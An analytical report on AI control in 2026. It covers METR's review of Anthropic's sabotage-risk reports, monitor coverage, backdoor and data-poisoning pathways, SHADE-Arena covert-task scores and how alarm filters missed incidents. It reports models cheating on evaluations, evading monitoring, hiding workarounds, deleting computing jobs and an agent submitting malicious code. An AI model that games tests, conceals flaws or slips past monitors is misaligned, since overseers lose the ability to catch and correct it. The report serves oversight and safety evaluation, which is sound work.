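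One reason for the doubt was misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught. While measuring the models' general ability, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not tested the two identically. METR took these cases as a sign that there might be other, possibly worse, undiscovered behaviour. Preliminary tests also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently when its separate reasoning was turned off, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6.

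METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR accepted the backdoor argument despite doubting one of its supporting claims, the absence of harmful goals. This is probably because Anthropic gives that claim only moderate weight in the backdoor argument and has network security as a separate defence. METR found significant problems with three of the eight pathways: widespread deliberate underperformance in safety research, poisoning of training data, and sabotage of government decisions. These are the only three for which Anthropic treats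 the absence of harmful goals as a strong mitigating factor.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not have that evidence.

Anthropic's April report shows how far its safeguards matched some of METR's requests a month later.

| METR's request | Position in April 2026 |
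|---|---|
| Monitor close to 100% of coding sessions, up from 10% | One monitor read all responses with extended thinking that most employees received through the most common agent tools. Another read a quarter of the actions in those tools, with their context |
| Try to defeat the monitors | A METR staff member did so for three weeks and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed |
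| Try to defeat pull-request review | Anthropic's description of this review included no such test |
| Use several different models for important reviews | Both monitors and the pull-request reviewer used Opus 4.6 |

The third request matters most for the backdoor pathway, because pull-request review is the check that directly inspects the finished code.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its company-wide risk report of February 2026, Anthropic assessed both how much its models added to the risk from other developers' models and how high the total risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. It rated the sabotage risk as very low but not negligible in its summary and found low risks in the other categories it examined. It used these findings to justify continuing to develop and deploy AI, concluding that this passed a societal cost-benefit test because it kept the company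 in a position to do useful things.

The rating changed as the models became more capable.

| Date | Models assessed | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
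| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | Low |

The June rating first appeared as "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June to match the body of the document.

In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but still rated it riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Employees were giving Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models and checking on it less often.

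The case for low risk also relied less on the model being unable to do the tasks that the pathways require. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to do all of them if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The case therefore relied more on the model's lack of harmful goals, its limited ability to act covertly, and the monitors.

New evidence about these safeguards was mixed. Anthropic trained a model to introduce flaws into code only in certain circumstances. Its alignment audit failed to detect this, but its monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. In all three earlier exercises, audits had caught the deliberately misaligned models. The improved monitor caught 93% of 69 runs in which Mythos Preview completed the side task on Minimal-LinuxBench, while the version in use when employees began working with the model caught 70%.

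The later stages of monitoring could filter out a true alarm. Anthropic mixed five records of simulated attacks into a day's ordinary traffic, and the process that filters the alarms passed four of them to a researcher. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the filter did not pass them on, probably because it focused on the main risk pathways.

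Anthropic kept all three reasons in the backdoor argument at moderate weight. It now thought that if Mythos Preview left a vulnerability in the code, the vulnerability would most likely be a side effect of working around a technical obstacle. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would hide such a vulnerability. It had found through monitoring that the model was dishonest about such workarounds, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two of every million responses.

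The April report ended with a warning that safeguards would have to improve faster to keep risks low as models became more capable. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the warning applied to failures like those seen in Mythos Preview, not to every future alignment risk.

Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said it did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, but it was not slowing development broadly.

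The covert-task scores alone would not have led to this change. With its reasoning visible, Mythos 5 had scored no higher on SHADE-Arena than Mythos Preview. The incidents added evidence of what models had actually done. When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the records of the incident during AISI's testing, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project.

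Covert skill is still central to the August argument because Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence of safety. That is reasonable only if its models could not have hidden sabotage. For harm that people can still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would probably make several attempts, that many would be visible to a monitor, that the monitor would catch at least one, and that people would respond in time. This argument requires all four steps to hold. If each held 90% of the time given the ones before it, all four would hold only 66% of the time.

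Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the August report moderately reassuring overall because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming things. This judgement assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

### Access for outside assessors

Outsiders with access to unpublished information can partly check that assumption. In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a list of statements about Opus 4 and asked it to confirm or explain each one. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report. The finding affected the main argument because such pressure can make a model's reasoning less useful to monitors.

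METR could not check everything it was told. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published its review. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into training Opus 4 than into earlier models.

Anthropic also had some control over publication. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, and judged that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. But Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, although METR reworded only one minor point because of that power. METR wanted future agreements to let the company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

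An assessor with wider access inside the company could check things that a published score doesn't show, such as how much of the important code people actually review, or whether a monitor's alarms reach someone with time to investigate.

### Fixed thresholds and overall judgement

A developer could instead commit in advance to act when a score passes a fixed threshold. Anthropic came close to this in February, when it listed findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions about Opus 4.6. One was a new model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which would "clearly be reason for concern". Another was a new method that let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on any of the sabotage tests. Opus 4.6 failed 82% of the time on SHADE-Arena with its reasoning visible, so the second condition would require a failure rate below 41% there, or a success rate above 59%, which is almost the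 same as the first condition.

Anthropic did not explain why it chose 60%, and the repeated-attempts argument does not lead to that number. If a model succeeded in 60% of its attempts and the monitor caught the other 40%, the monitor would have a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once in ten independent attempts. If one success were enough to cause a catastrophe, even an 18% success rate would be alarming. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many successes the harm requires and whether people could undo the damage.

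A fixed threshold also loses its meaning when the prompts or the monitor change. The highest SHADE-Arena score Anthropic had published by September 2026 was 26%, far below the threshold. A rule based on this score alone would have required no change between February and August, when Anthropic decided that the risk had risen.

Overall judgement can take such incidents into account, but it also lets the developer explain away bad news. When its audit missed the deliberately misaligned model in April, Anthropic said this was consistent with its view that audits can miss rare behaviour. That is fair, but Anthropic had not said beforehand what kind of audit failure would change its mind. METR similarly criticised the February report for not specifying how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to cast doubt on the claim that it had no dangerous goals. Unlike the February report,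 the April report did not list thresholds. Anthropic said only that many findings could change its assessment, and that it would probably repeat the analysis for new training runs that might change it.

Thresholds and human judgment work best together. A threshold can require the company to investigate, and people can then weigh the score against everything else they know. This keeps the company from ignoring an inconvenient result, and it does not treat a low score as proof of safety.

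For backdoors, February's list included a better trigger than any SHADE-Arena score. Anthropic said it would reconsider if a model about as capable as Opus 4.6 could insert a working backdoor that stayed in Anthropic's production code undetected, even if the model had been told to insert it. Testing this would measure how well the company's real reviewers catch backdoors in its own code, without having to extrapolate from another test. It would also meet METR's request for an attempt to defeat pull-request review.

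Such a test could be small. If reviewers caught 10 of 20 independently planted flaws, the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from about 30% to 70%, enough to show that they catch more than 20% of flaws of the kind tested. The company would have to keep the planted flaws out of systems in use.
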